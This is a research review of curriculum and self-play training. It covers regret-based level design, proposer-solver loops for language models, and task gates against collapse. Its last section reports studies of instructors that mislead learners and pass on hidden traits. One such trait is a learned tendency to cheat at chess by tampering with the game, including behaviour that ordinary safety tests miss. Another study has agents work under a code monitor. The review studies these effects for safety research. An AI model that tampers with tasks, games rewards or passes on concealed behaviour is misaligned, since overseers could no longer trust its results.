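| Prioritised Level Replay, MaxMC | 0.02 | 84% |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.01 | 94% |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 0.01 | 97% |
| Random levels | 0.01 | 69% |
| Random levels selected by p(1 − p) | 0.22 | 59% |

Regret-based methods, which are meant to find levels where the learner can improve, had mostly stored levels it could already solve. These levels were hardly more instructive than random ones and were easier on average. The difficulty comparison is rough, because the bottom two rows come from a different learner and some of the random levels may have been impossible. The effect also showed in training, where none of the regret-based methods did better than random levels with four robots.

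The last row of the table comes from Rutherford and colleagues' own method, Sampling for Learnability. For the single robot, it tests the current learner on 5,000 random levels, calculates p(1 − p) for each, and trains on the 100 with the highest values. It reselects levels every 50 updates. The instructor is a fixed rule, so it needs no training.

Researchers usually test such learners on a few hand-drawn levels. Rutherford and colleagues argue that these are arbitrary and don't show how a learner performs in its worst cases. They sampled 10,000 random solvable levels, found the small share on which each learner did worst, and tested the learner on those again so that bad luck in the first round wouldn't affect its score. Sampling for Learnability did better than training on random levels and the regret-based methods in all four environments, although most methods were about equal on Minigrid's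 hand-drawn mazes.

The extra trials added little time for the single robot, where a run took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for ordinary Prioritised Level Replay. With four robots, a run took about 25 hours, compared with 18 for ACCEL. Rutherford and colleagues gave all methods the same number of updates in the four-robot comparison, rather than the same computing time, so the result somewhat favours their method.

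In the single-robot environment, the methods failed mainly because their regret estimates were bad, not because regret is the wrong goal. The program could check which levels were solvable. On those levels, 1 − p is close to true regret, and an instructor that used it matched Sampling for Learnability. Without the check, the same score did badly because it favoured impossible levels. Replacing MaxMC with p(1 − p) inside Prioritised Level Replay also improved the results. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that a robot with such a limited view predicts its own returns poorly, which makes any estimate based on those predictions unreliable.

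The exact shape of p(1 − p) seems to matter less than which levels it excludes. In the single-robot and XLand-Minigrid environments, a version that gave the same score to every level with some successes and some failures did worse than p(1 − p) but still beat the regret-based methods. Much of the gain thus came from skipping levels that were already mastered or never solved. The score only suits tasks with a clear pass or fail and no randomness, because with randomness it would favour levels decided by chance.

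### A new estimate and a guarantee

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, keep regret as the goal and look for a better way to estimate it. They observe that positive value loss favors levels where the learner does better than predicted, even though a hard level should make it do worse than predicted. MaxMC needs at least one good attempt at a level to estimate regret well, which is unlikely on the hardest levels.

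The Maximised Negative Advantage estimate measures how far the learner's prospects fall from their best point. Suppose a learner in a maze predicts a return of 0.4 at the start, 0.7 when it reaches a promising corridor, and 0.2 when it finds a locked door at the end. With no rewards along the way and no discounting, the drop from the corridor to the door is 0.5. The full estimate averages such drops over the whole attempt, using stretches of different lengths.

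An overconfident learner could produce large drops on an impossible level, so Mead and colleagues give a score of zero to any level the learner has never solved. This also excludes solvable levels that are still beyond the learner. PAIRED has the same problem when both its learners fail.

They tested the estimate on mazes that may contain a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the learner can ignore both, but in a few the door blocks the only route to the goal. On test mazes that required the key, Prioritised Level Replay did very badly with either of the older estimates, but with the new one it did best among the existing level-selection methods. Sampling for Learnability also did poorly. Mead and colleagues suggest this is because p(1 − p) uses only the final result of an attempt, so it gives a 50% success rate the same score whether the learner is struggling with a long detour or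 with its first locked door.

In larger mazes, random generation is less likely to produce useful arrangements of key and door. Mead and colleagues therefore brought back the trained designer, but had it build the maze section by section as the learner explores, so that it can earn a reward for each section instead of only at the end. This worked much better than selecting from random levels when the training mazes grew from 13 × 13 squares to 17 × 17 and 21 × 21, but training took about four times as long.

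Monette and colleagues addressed the missing guarantee. Their instructor doesn't draw levels. It holds a fixed set of them and adjusts the probability y_i of choosing each level i to maximise

Σ y_i s_i + αH(y),

where s_i is the learner's regret on level i, H(y) is the entropy of the probabilities, and α is a positive weight. Entropy is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread, so the second term stops the instructor from setting a single level over and over. It also means that, for any given learner, there is exactly one best set of probabilities. If the instructor then adjusts much faster than the learner, training provably reaches a point where small changes would help neither of them.

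This guarantee is weaker than PAIRED's in one way, because a learner at such a point may still fail on some solvable levels. But it doesn't assume that training reaches an equilibrium. It covers scores such as regret, where the learner's gain is the instructor's loss, but not p(1 − p), because a learner that improves from 20% to 50% raises the instructor's score as well as its own. It also doesn't cover the program that Monette and colleagues actually ran, which replaces levels during training and uses a different learning algorithm.

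Their results fit the earlier diagnosis. On Minigrid, where they could compute regret exactly, using it produced more robust learners than any other version, including the one with p(1 − p). On XLand-Minigrid, where they could only estimate regret, the new method beat earlier ones by a wide margin with p(1 − p) but not with estimated regret. True regret seems to be a good reward for an instructor when a program can calculate it. When it can't, p(1 − p) seems safer in many pass/fail tasks, though the locked doors are an exception. Both replies come from teams that include three of the researchers who wrote *No Regrets*, so tests by other groups would make these conclusions firmer.

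### Wrong beliefs about what is common

Even an instructor that finds instructive levels can give the learner false expectations by presenting some situations more often than they really occur. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, demonstrate this with a game in which the learner goes through up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct in each level, and the learner can't tell which. Choosing the apple when it is correct earns a reward of 3, and choosing the banana when it is correct earns 10.

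In the real distribution of levels, the apple is correct 70% of the time. Suppose an instructor raises this to 80% during training. A learner that reaches the last room then gets the following average returns.

| Levels where the apple is correct | Always eat the apple | Always eat the banana |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (real) | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 80% (training) | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The learner correctly concludes from its training that it should eat apples. In real use it earns 2.1 on average, although it could have earned 3.0. The better choice changes when the apple's share passes 10/13 (about 77%).

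An instructor rewarded for regret has an incentive to shift the proportions of apple and banana levels. If the learner always eats bananas, it has regret only on apple levels, so the instructor sets more of those until the learner switches to apples. The learner then has regret only on banana levels, so the instructor sets more of those instead. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the proportions fluctuated in this way under Prioritised Level Replay, and the learner did worse than one trained on random levels.

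The fault arises only when the learner lacks the relevant fact. If a sign in each level named the correct fruit, the learner could follow it whatever the proportions. In the fruit game, the remedy is to let the instructor keep control of the rooms but have the program draw the correct fruit at its real frequency. With this change, the learner settled on bananas and got through more rooms.

That remedy is less attractive when the hidden fact is a rare danger that the learner needs to practise handling. Jiang and colleagues' second example is a car racing on a track with patches of invisible ice. Ice covers about 6% of the track on average, so a learner that trains with the real amount of ice gets little practice driving on it. But a learner that trains mostly on icy tracks may drive too slowly on dry ones.

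Their correction, SAMPLR, lets the instructor choose the tracks but changes what the learner learns from each step:

1. From the drive so far and the real frequency of ice, the program calculates how likely ice is on the rest of the track.
2. A second simulator copies the car's exact position and speed, redraws the hidden ice according to those probabilities, and carries out the learner's action.
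3. The learner trains on the reward and the next situation from the second simulator.

The learner can therefore spend more time in difficult situations, while outcomes there still occur as often as they really would, given what it has observed. The table shows average returns on long Formula 1 tracks that the learners had never seen.

| Ice on the test track | Random levels | Prioritised Level Replay | Replay with ice at its real frequency | SAMPLR |
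|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real frequency | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

SAMPLR performed as well as the simple remedy when ice appeared at its real frequency, and better on icier tracks. Without a correction, the instructor had shown the learner too little ice. Jiang and colleagues think this happened because ice-free tracks bring higher returns, and the regret estimate rises with returns. Rutherford and colleagues later measured the same bias towards easy levels.

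The correction requires a simulator that can return to any exact state and a designer who knows how common ice actually is. Jiang and colleagues met both requirements, and their second simulator was a perfect copy of the first.

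## Language models that write the learner's problems

An instructor that picks tasks from a list or arranges the walls of a maze can use only what its designers supplied. A language model can write new problems, with answers, on almost any subject. Some of these problems may make no sense, and some of the answers may be wrong, so training on the model's output requires a way to check the problems as well as a reward for the instructor.

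### The proposer-solver loop

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a language model on problems that it wrote for itself. The same parameters serve both roles, and the prompt tells the model whether to act as the instructor (the "proposer") or the learner (the "solver"). Most tasks go through four steps:

1. The instructor reads a few earlier tasks and writes a different one, which consists of a short Python program and an input.
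2. Python runs the program. The task enters the training set only if the program finishes without an error, avoids a list of risky packages and gives the same output twice.
3. The learner attempts the task several times, and Python checks its answers.
4. The training algorithm updates the model on the rewards from both roles.

Suppose a program reverses a list and drops the first item, and the input is [1, 2, 3]. Python returns [2, 1]. One kind of task gives the learner the program and the input and asks for the output. Another gives the program and the output and asks for an input that fits, so [1, 2, 3] and [1, 2, 99] are both correct. A third gives a short description and some inputs with their outputs, and asks for the program. Python then tests the learner's program on inputs the learner hasn't seen.

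The learner gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The instructor's reward for a task is 1 − p, where p is the share of attempts on which the learner succeeds, or 0 if the learner never solves it. This favours the hardest tasks that the learner solves at least once, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, the instructor gets 0.875 for a task solved once and 0.5 for a task solved four times. Giving 0 for unsolved tasks removes the incentive to set impossible ones, much like the rule that Mead and colleagues added to their regret estimate.

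Absolute Zero's training loop started from a single program that returns its input unchanged. It raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best comparison model, which trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems, averaged 48.6%, but it had started from a general language model rather than a coding one. Starting from that same general model, Absolute Zero reached about 46.8%, going by the gains that Zhao and colleagues report. Training on self-written tasks therefore came close to training on curated ones, but Absolute Zero's lead depended on starting from the coding model. The "Zero" in its name refers only to the training tasks, since the model had already learned from large amounts of human text and code.

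*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains the two roles as separate models. The instructor, called the challenger, is rewarded most for questions at the edge of the learner's ability. *LongZero* (2026) notes that Absolute Zero checks its tasks by running code, while R-Zero relies on its own two models. R-Zero treats the learner's most common answer as the correct one. This allows training on questions that no program can check, but if the learner usually gives the same wrong answer, training reinforces the mistake.

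### SOAR, step by step

Sundaram and colleagues reward the instructor for the learner's progress on real problems, which makes their system, SOAR, a direct attempt at the two-level objective. The instructor and learner both start as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The target problems are ones that this model failed in all 128 attempts. Half are for training and half for testing, which gives 359 and 360 problems from the MATH collection. Each round has five steps:

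1. The instructor receives a fixed prompt that asks for an original mathematics problem with its answer. It writes 256 of these, and the program divides them into four sets of 64.
2. Four copies of the learner train on each set for ten steps.
3. Each copy attempts 64 hard problems from the training half. A set's reward is the average accuracy of its four copies minus the learner's accuracy before those ten steps.
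4. The training algorithm makes the instructor more likely to write problems like those in the best sets.
5. The program discards the copies and resets the learner, unless the average gain over the last three rounds exceeds one percentage point. In that case, it keeps a copy that trained on the round's best set, and later sets have to improve on this stronger learner.

The instructor has no access to the hard problems, so it can't copy their answers into its exercises. The gains it learns from are tiny. A gain of one percentage point on 64 problems is less than one problem, so the program can detect it only by averaging over many copies. Even for this small model, a full run of up to 200 rounds took 48 to 60 hours on 32 high-end processors.

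Sundaram and colleagues then collected the sets that had led the program to keep a copy, 128 to 256 problems per run. They trained new learners on these problems and the hard training problems. The table shows pass@32, the share of hard test problems that a learner solves at least once in 32 attempts. HARP is another collection of competition problems.

| Training | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 6.4% |
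| Hard problems only | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| Plus problems from an instructor rewarded for learnability | 14.1% | 9.6% |
| Plus SOAR's problems | 18.9% | 12.3% |
| Plus 128 real problems from the same collection | 21.8% | 8.7% |
| Plus the full MATH training set | 22.0% | 16.2% |

The untrained learner solves a few of the problems because these are fresh attempts. On MATH, adding SOAR's problems improved on direct training by 9.3 points, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs. Direct training with four times as many attempts per problem still fell short, at 12.4%. SOAR's problems also helped on a third collection that was not used in the instructor's reward. The learner remained weak, however, and its accuracy with a single attempt at each MATH problem rose only from 0.5% to 1.7%.

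The trained instructor was no better than the original model at solving the hard problems, which is further evidence that teaching and solving are separate skills. The original model's best problem sets helped learners about as much as the trained instructor's, but it wrote good sets less consistently, so training mostly made an existing skill more reliable.

### Useful problems with wrong answers

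For comparison, Sundaram and colleagues trained three instructors on a learnability reward like the one in Absolute Zero. Learners taught by one of these instructors made little or no progress on any of the three collections. Three instructors are too few to show how often this failure happens.

The learnability reward rose smoothly during training while the instructors' problems became more alike. In the table, the diversity score estimates how many distinct ideas a set of 128 problems contains. For the other two columns, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether about 380 problems from each source made sense and whether their answers were correct.

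| Source of the problems | Diversity | Makes sense | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained instructor | 34.9 | 53.6% | 23.2% |
| Instructor rewarded for learnability | 10.8 | 63.5% | 55.5% |
| SOAR's final instructor (MATH) | 32.0 | 70.0%* | 36.5%* |
| Problems that led SOAR to keep a learner | 28.3 | 64.6% | 32.8% |

*These two figures combine SOAR instructors trained on MATH and HARP.

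The learnability instructors gave the most correct answers, but their problems helped learners less. Only 32.8% of the problems that improved SOAR's learners had correct answers. One problem asked for "the value of x" in a formula that defines a function, so there was nothing to solve. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that varied, coherent questions matter more than correct answers when a learner is stuck.

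Part of the explanation may be that a wrong answer from the instructor often does little harm. SOAR's learner earns its full reward only by matching the instructor's answer. If that answer is wrong and no attempt matches it, all the attempts earn about the same reward, so the update is small. The harm would be greater if the learner often made the same mistake as the instructor.

### What a task gate prevents

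SOAR checks only the format of each problem. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) found in *Survive or Collapse* that a similar loop needs a much stricter check. Their 4-billion-parameter model writes Python programs and learns to predict what they output. A task gate admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, every response in a readable format enters the training set.

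The learner's reward has two versions. The first is 1 if the learner's answer matches the program's real output and 0 otherwise. The second is the share of the learner's sixteen attempts that give the same answer, regardless of the real output. The instructor's reward is always the learner's failure rate on the task, measured against either the real output or the instructor's own claimed answer.

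The table gives the learner's final accuracy. Its starting accuracy was about 14% in Python and 53% in a simpler test language with fifteen operations, where every valid program outputs one whole number.

| Instructor's reward uses | Learner's reward uses | Python, gate on | Python, gate off | Test language, gate on | Test language, gate off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | 71% | 0.2% | 61% | 50% |
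| Own claimed answer | Real output | – | 0.6% | – | 58% |
| Real output | Agreement | 67% | 0.2% | 63% | 38% |
| Own claimed answer | Agreement | 67% | 0.7% | 60% | 18% |

In Python, the gate made every tested reward stable, including the agreement reward, which gives the learner no information about the correct answer. Without the gate, every combination fell below 1%. Pu and colleagues conclude that stability depends on which tasks enter training, and that no reward they tested can replace the gate.

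Results in the simpler language limit this conclusion, because learners rewarded for the real output stayed near their starting accuracy there even without the gate. Pu and colleagues explain that programs in this language cannot have the ambiguous outputs that the gate would exclude. Smaller differences in these columns mean little, since the test had only 150 problems and each score has a standard error of about 4 points.

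### How a learner agrees on the wrong answer

Suppose the correct output is 12, but nine of the learner's sixteen attempts give 7 and the other seven give 12. Under the agreement reward, each 7 receives 9/16 and each 12 receives 7/16, so the update makes 7 more likely. Once all sixteen attempts give 7, they all receive the maximum reward of 1. The training algorithm then has no difference in reward to learn from, and the learner keeps answering 7.

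This can happen on any task, but Pu and colleagues argue that agreement is easiest on ambiguous ones. With the gate off, ambiguous tasks enter training and can bring the learner more reward than clear ones. Within about 200 steps of training without the gate, the learner's reward was near its maximum but its accuracy was near zero. With the gate on, reward and accuracy stayed close together, possibly because correct attempts at a clear task all give the same answer, while wrong ones tend to differ.

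Learners rewarded for predicting the real output failed in a different way. The instructor began to write programs whose output depended on chance details, such as the order in which Python lists the members of a set. Nobody can predict such an output, so the reward carried no information. This explains why the learners stopped improving, but it doesn't fully explain why they lost the ability they started with.

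The gate can also let some of these programs through, because two runs of a program that prints one of two words at random will print the same word half the time.

### Why knowing the truth made things worse

When the gate was off and the learner was rewarded for agreement, the collapse came sooner if the instructor's reward used the real output. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They explain that an instructor with access to the real output writes clean, well-structured programs, and that the learner's attempts agree on an answer most easily for such programs, so the learner reaches a false consensus faster.

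The reward formula suggests another reason, which Pu and colleagues don't test. An instructor whose reward is the learner's true failure rate earns the maximum when every attempt gives the same wrong answer, so it has an incentive to keep setting such tasks. An instructor that relies on its own claimed answer may make the same mistake as the learner, and then it earns nothing for that task.

The evidence for the paradox is weak. In Python, the two runs differed in speed but both ended near zero. In the simpler language, the learner ended with a better result when its instructor had access to the truth, at 38% rather than 18%.

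Pu and colleagues also tested a gate that wrongly let in some programs, using the agreement reward and an instructor that relied on its own answers. When the gate let in 5% of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between reward and accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely changed. At 20%, accuracy was still 65%, but at 40% it was 0.4%. The average over several kinds of test was still slightly above its starting value in the 40% case, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the collapse.

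The drawback of a strict gate is that the loop runs out of new material. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the instructor's proposals entered the training set. To see whether loosening the gate would help, Pu and colleagues introduced a 5% leak after 150 steps. By step 500, accuracy was 48%, compared with 69% under the strict gate. This result is hard to reconcile with the 67% they report when the same leak was present from the start, which suggests that results may vary considerably between runs.

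### Do the two results conflict?

SOAR's learners improved when trained on problems that were mostly wrong, while Pu and colleagues' Python learners collapsed whenever training included unchecked tasks. These results are compatible because the two systems differ in several important ways.

The two papers use the word "grounded" differently. Pu and colleagues call a reward grounded when it uses the correct answer to the task the instructor has just written, while Sundaram and colleagues call it grounded when it uses the learner's results on separate, real problems. SOAR's instructor can therefore receive a grounded reward for a problem with a wrong answer, as long as practising on it improves the learner's results on the real problems.

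The instructors' rewards also differ. Pu and colleagues' instructors are all rewarded more when the learner fails, and none is rewarded for the learner's improvement, so the finding that no reward works without a gate doesn't cover SOAR's reward, which is based on improvement. The results agree where the designs overlap. Sundaram and colleagues' comparison instructors had a difficulty-based reward and no check beyond format, and one of the three failed.

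SOAR's reset may also filter out harmful problem sets. A harmful set affects only temporary copies of the learner, which the program then discards. In Pu and colleagues' loop, every update is permanent and admitted tasks can return in later training. Over 200 rounds, SOAR's instructor writes about 51,000 problems, of which at most 256 contribute to a learner that the program keeps. SOAR selects whole sets by their effect, rather than single tasks by their validity as the gate does.

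This last point is an inference from SOAR's design, and neither team tested it directly. When Sundaram and colleagues never kept an improved learner, the instructor's problems became less useful. It would be more informative to keep every copy, good or bad, and check whether the learner collapsed. SOAR's learners also trained for a much shorter time on each set, and the final ones practised on real problems with correct answers. Either difference could have protected them from collapse.

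### A guide for the instructor

A strict gate can ensure that tasks are valid, but not that they are useful. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step. For each theorem that the learner hasn't yet proved, the instructor writes a related but easier one for practice. The learner attempts each theorem of either kind eight times. The instructor gets no reward for a practice theorem that the learner never proves or that is among the easiest 30%. For the rest, its reward is the learner's failure rate.

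With only this reward, the instructor eventually wrote long, contrived theorems. Over 80% had conclusions made of several statements joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the target theorems, and the average conclusion was nearly ten times as long. The learner proved more of these practice theorems than of better-designed ones, but it proved fewer of the targets. Lean checked every proof, so false consensus did not cause the problem.

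The remedy is a third role, the guide, which is a fixed copy of the starting model that scores each practice theorem for clarity and relevance to the target. The program multiplies the guide's score by the difficulty reward. For example, a contrived theorem with a difficulty reward of 0.75 and a guide score of 0.2 would earn 0.15, while a clear and relevant one with a difficulty reward of 0.5 and a guide score of 0.9 would earn 0.45.

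With the guide, the instructor's theorems stayed similar to the targets in length and form. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each run and estimated that the learner would eventually prove 67.1% of the targets with the guide and 65.5% without it. The difference is small, given that fitting the curve to random halves of the data moved the main estimate by 1.1%, but the guided learner was ahead throughout training.

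Showing the instructor an unproved target seems to have mattered more than the guide. An instructor with neither a target nor the guide did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone. An instructor that saw the targets but never trained did better than both, until the learner mastered the kinds of theorem that instructor wrote.

After 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-parameter learner had proved more of the 3,323 targets than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts per target. The learner had an advantage in this comparison because it made about 1,900 attempts per target, including attempts at practice theorems. Its total also includes targets proved at any time during training, so it measures success at finding particular proofs rather than the ability to prove new theorems.

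The guide is another proxy that the instructor could learn to exploit. Bailey and colleagues read the theorems generated in a long trial run, then wrote instructions telling the guide to mark down the flaws they saw. A theorem with a new kind of flaw could still score well. They expect harder problems to require a guide that also learns, for example from which practice theorems came shortly before a successful proof.

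### Beyond mathematics and code

These experiments trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and nearly all their tasks came from mathematics or programming. Results could differ for larger models, which may write better problems but may also be better at exploiting a flawed reward. They could also differ in other fields, because mathematics and programming are unusual in that a program can often check the answers. Bailey and colleagues point out that an instructor for a robot would have to supply a goal, a simulated environment and a reward function, while their own instructor only had to write a theorem.

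*Dr. Zero* (2026) extends the loop to models that answer questions by searching, and *MM-Zero* (2026) extends it to models that interpret images, adding a third role that writes code to draw the pictures. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to use software tools. The instructor writes a user's request, a list of available tools and the correct command. A program rewards the instructor for naming a tool on the list, filling in every required setting and using values that appear in the request.

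Acikgoz and colleagues also keep only the finished tasks on which the learner's repeated answers agree with the instructor's. This should remove many errors, but it can't detect mistakes that both models make, and they may share some because they start as copies of the same model.

For tasks that no program can check, such as creative writing, *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the instructor and learner, using pairs of better and worse answers defined in advance. The judge's errors then affect the training of the other two models, which could learn to exploit them.

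## Instructors with harmful aims or hidden traits

The failures described so far were unintended and arose because the instructor had a badly chosen reward or relied on information the learner lacked. But an instructor may also aim to harm the learner, or it may teach the task well and pass on a trait that nobody thought to measure. Harm to the learner's ability usually lowers its test scores, but a hidden trait may not affect them.

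### Misleading explanations

In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) had a language model instructor mislead a smaller learner model. The learner answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, and got 58.5% right without help. The instructor could explain only some of the questions. For each question, it predicted how much its explanation would raise or lower the learner's confidence in the right answer.

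A helpful instructor first explains the questions where its explanations have the largest predicted benefit. Saha and colleagues reversed this order, so the instructor started with the questions where the predicted harm was greatest. In a separate test, they kept the helpful order but gave the instructor false explanations to imitate, such as one in which strawberries grow high up on trees. The table shows the learner's accuracy.

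| Questions explained | Random order | Most harmful first | Most helpful first | Most helpful first, false examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60.4% | 53.0% | 67.8% | 67.0% |
| 60% | 61.0% | 50.8% | 71.2% | 68.7% |
| 100% | 63.0% | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, performance fell to chance when instructors intentionally misled the learner. The drop came entirely from which questions the instructor chose to explain, because the explanations themselves were ordinary attempts to help. When the instructor had to explain every question, the order no longer mattered and the harm disappeared. Reading the explanations one at a time would not reveal that the instructor had chosen the questions to do harm.

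False examples lowered accuracy by only 0.2 to 3.2 points, and the learner still did better than without help. This was a mild test of deception, since the instructor still chose the questions where help was most useful. None of these tests changed the learner's parameters, so they don't show whether the harm would last.

### Good answers, bad lessons

Antidistillation sampling causes lasting harm to the learner, but its purpose is defensive. Companies that sell access to reasoning models worry that competitors will use the models' written reasoning to train their own. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) shifts a model's choice of words towards ones that would make a stand-in for the learner perform worse if it trained on them, while keeping the text likely enough that the original model can still solve problems.

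The instructor could still answer about 70% of mathematics problems correctly, while learners trained on its reasoning became less accurate than they were before training. Making the instructor's word choice more random could also spoil its reasoning as teaching material, but only when the instructor's own accuracy fell to 20%. The real learner came from a different model family than the stand-in, so the method does not require knowing exactly which model will copy the instructor.

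Correct answers therefore don't prove that instruction is good. A filter that kept only reasoning with a correct final answer would pass about 70% of this instructor's output, although it isn't clear whether that part alone would cause the damage. SOAR's learners improved by practising on problems whose answers were mostly wrong, so wrong answers don't prove that instruction is bad either.

Someone who read the instructor's reasoning might notice something wrong. In one published sample, the instructor writes strings of unrelated words and declines to help with sales calculations before solving the problem correctly. That sample comes from a setting where the instructor scored 70.8%. A sample from a weaker setting, where it scored 82%, looks almost normal.

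### A preference hidden in numbers

In the first form of teacher hacking, a learner absorbs its instructor's errors on the task it is practising. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a learner can also absorb a trait that has nothing to do with the task, an effect they call subliminal learning. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, describe the original experiment, which works roughly as follows:

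1. A prompt tells the instructor that it loves owls.
2. The instructor continues lists of random numbers, and a program discards any reply that contains anything else.
3. A fresh copy of the same starting model trains on the remaining numbers, without seeing the prompt about owls.
4. When a researcher asks for its favourite animal, the learner names owls more often than before.

The preference did not transfer when the two models had different origins, for example with GPT-4.1 as the instructor and a Qwen model as the learner.

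Cloud and colleagues explain the effect with an argument about gradients. Suppose the instructor and learner start with the same parameters, and the instructor then takes one small training step, v, in the direction that strengthens a trait fastest. On an unrelated input, the instructor's output now differs from the learner's by about Jv, where the matrix J describes how the output changes with the parameters. A learner that trains to reduce the squared difference moves in the direction JᵀJv. The inner product of that direction with the instructor's step is

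v · JᵀJv = ‖Jv‖².

Because a square is never negative, the learner's step never points away from the instructor's. To a first approximation, imitating the instructor therefore either strengthens the trait or leaves it unchanged, whatever data the learner trains on.

For example, take a model with two parameters, a and b, that both start at 0. Training on the trait raises the instructor's a to 0.1. On an input unrelated to the trait, the model's output is 2a + b, so the instructor outputs 0.2 and the learner outputs 0. With a step size of 0.1, the learner's update raises its b to 0.02 and its a to 0.04, closer to the instructor's a. A learner that started with b at 0.5 would output 0.5, which is too high, so the update would lower its a to −0.06, further from the instructor's.

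This argument covers only a single small step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether it holds over a full training run. Their instructor network learned to recognise handwritten digits and had three extra outputs that didn't represent any digit. The learner started with the same initial parameters as the instructor and trained only to match those three outputs on images of random noise. It recognised an average of 55.3% of real digits over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

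The learner's updates pointed only very slightly in the direction that improved digit recognition, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but their small effects accumulated enough to improve it. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each update in that direction, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the learner matched the three outputs as well as before.

### Does the starting model have to match?

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the instructor and learner must share a starting point, because the learner needs the same internal structures as the instructor to trace a pattern in the numbers back to the trait that caused it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found otherwise in small models that had never trained as chat assistants. They gave instructors a preference for an animal, trained learners on the instructors'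 numbers, and compared these learners with controls trained on numbers from models without the preference.

The table shows the share of learners whose preference exceeded that of every control, and the median rise in those learners' probability of naming the animal.

| Instructor and learner | Learners above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
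| Different initial parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared start is therefore not necessary, but it made the effect far larger in these experiments. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often required training so long that the learner's general language ability got worse.

In on-policy distillation, it was much less clear that traits pass more easily when the instructor and learner share a starting model. A preference for bears passed from instructor to learner in 26 of 30 pairs with different starting models. In 13 of the 30, the learner picked up more of the preference from that instructor than from one built on its own starting model.

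### Skills and cheating

A liking for owls is a simple trait that a one-line prompt can produce. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether more complicated traits also transfer. They trained an instructor to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer unrelated requests. A learner trained on these answers improved its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control learner trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. When the researchers trained only the attention layers of both models, the learner reached 59.8%. No prompt they tried raised the untrained model above 29.8%.

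Dubiński and colleagues also tested a tendency to cheat, using a chess game that the model could win only by tampering with it, for example by overwriting the positions of the pieces. They altered the instructor's internal activations so that it cheated in nearly every game. The instructor then wrote 100,000 number sequences, and three learners trained on them.

| Model | Games in which it tried to cheat |
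|---|---|
| Original model | 10.9% |
| Learners taught by control instructors | At most 7.3% |
| Learners taught by the cheating instructor | 50.0%, 62.5% and 62.5% |

The control instructors included the original model and versions of it with random alterations of the same strength. Their results make it unlikely that training on numbers or disturbing the instructor's activations is enough to cause cheating. With 64 games per learner, the difference between 50.0% and 62.5% could be due to chance, but the gap between those rates and the controls' could not.

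The chess learners received the instructor's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens as well as the numbers it wrote. A company that distils its own models has this access, but an outsider may not. In another experiment, learners had to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. They made substantial progress with the probabilities, but learned only the answer format from the text alone. Letter counting did transfer through text alone. Dubiński and colleagues can't yet explain why transfer is strong in some settings and weak in others, and they present their results as proof that transfer can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does.

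Behaviour that appears only under particular conditions also transferred, so a compromised instructor can pass on behaviour that ordinary safety tests miss.

### AI researchers as instructors

These risks are becoming more practical because AI agents have begun to design training meant to make other models safer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to reduce in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours, in a repeated cycle:

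1. The agent reads a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then describes a new training method in a short paper.
2. A monitor, also built on Opus 4.8, reads the code and approves or rejects it.
3. The method trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
4. A separate program scores the trained model and publishes the result to all five agents.

The agent's goal is a high combined score on three to five safety benchmarks. The score is a geometric mean, which falls to zero if the model fails to improve on any one of them. Chen and colleagues added several safeguards against false gains:

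- The target model may not train on text from the agent, from a frontier model or from any larger model.
- The agent never sees the test questions, and one benchmark for each problem stays completely hidden from it.
- The monitor rejects code that does something materially different from the written description.
- A method fails if it significantly lowers the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

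The top-ranked method improved results on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour for ideas, so developers have a strong incentive to use such agents.

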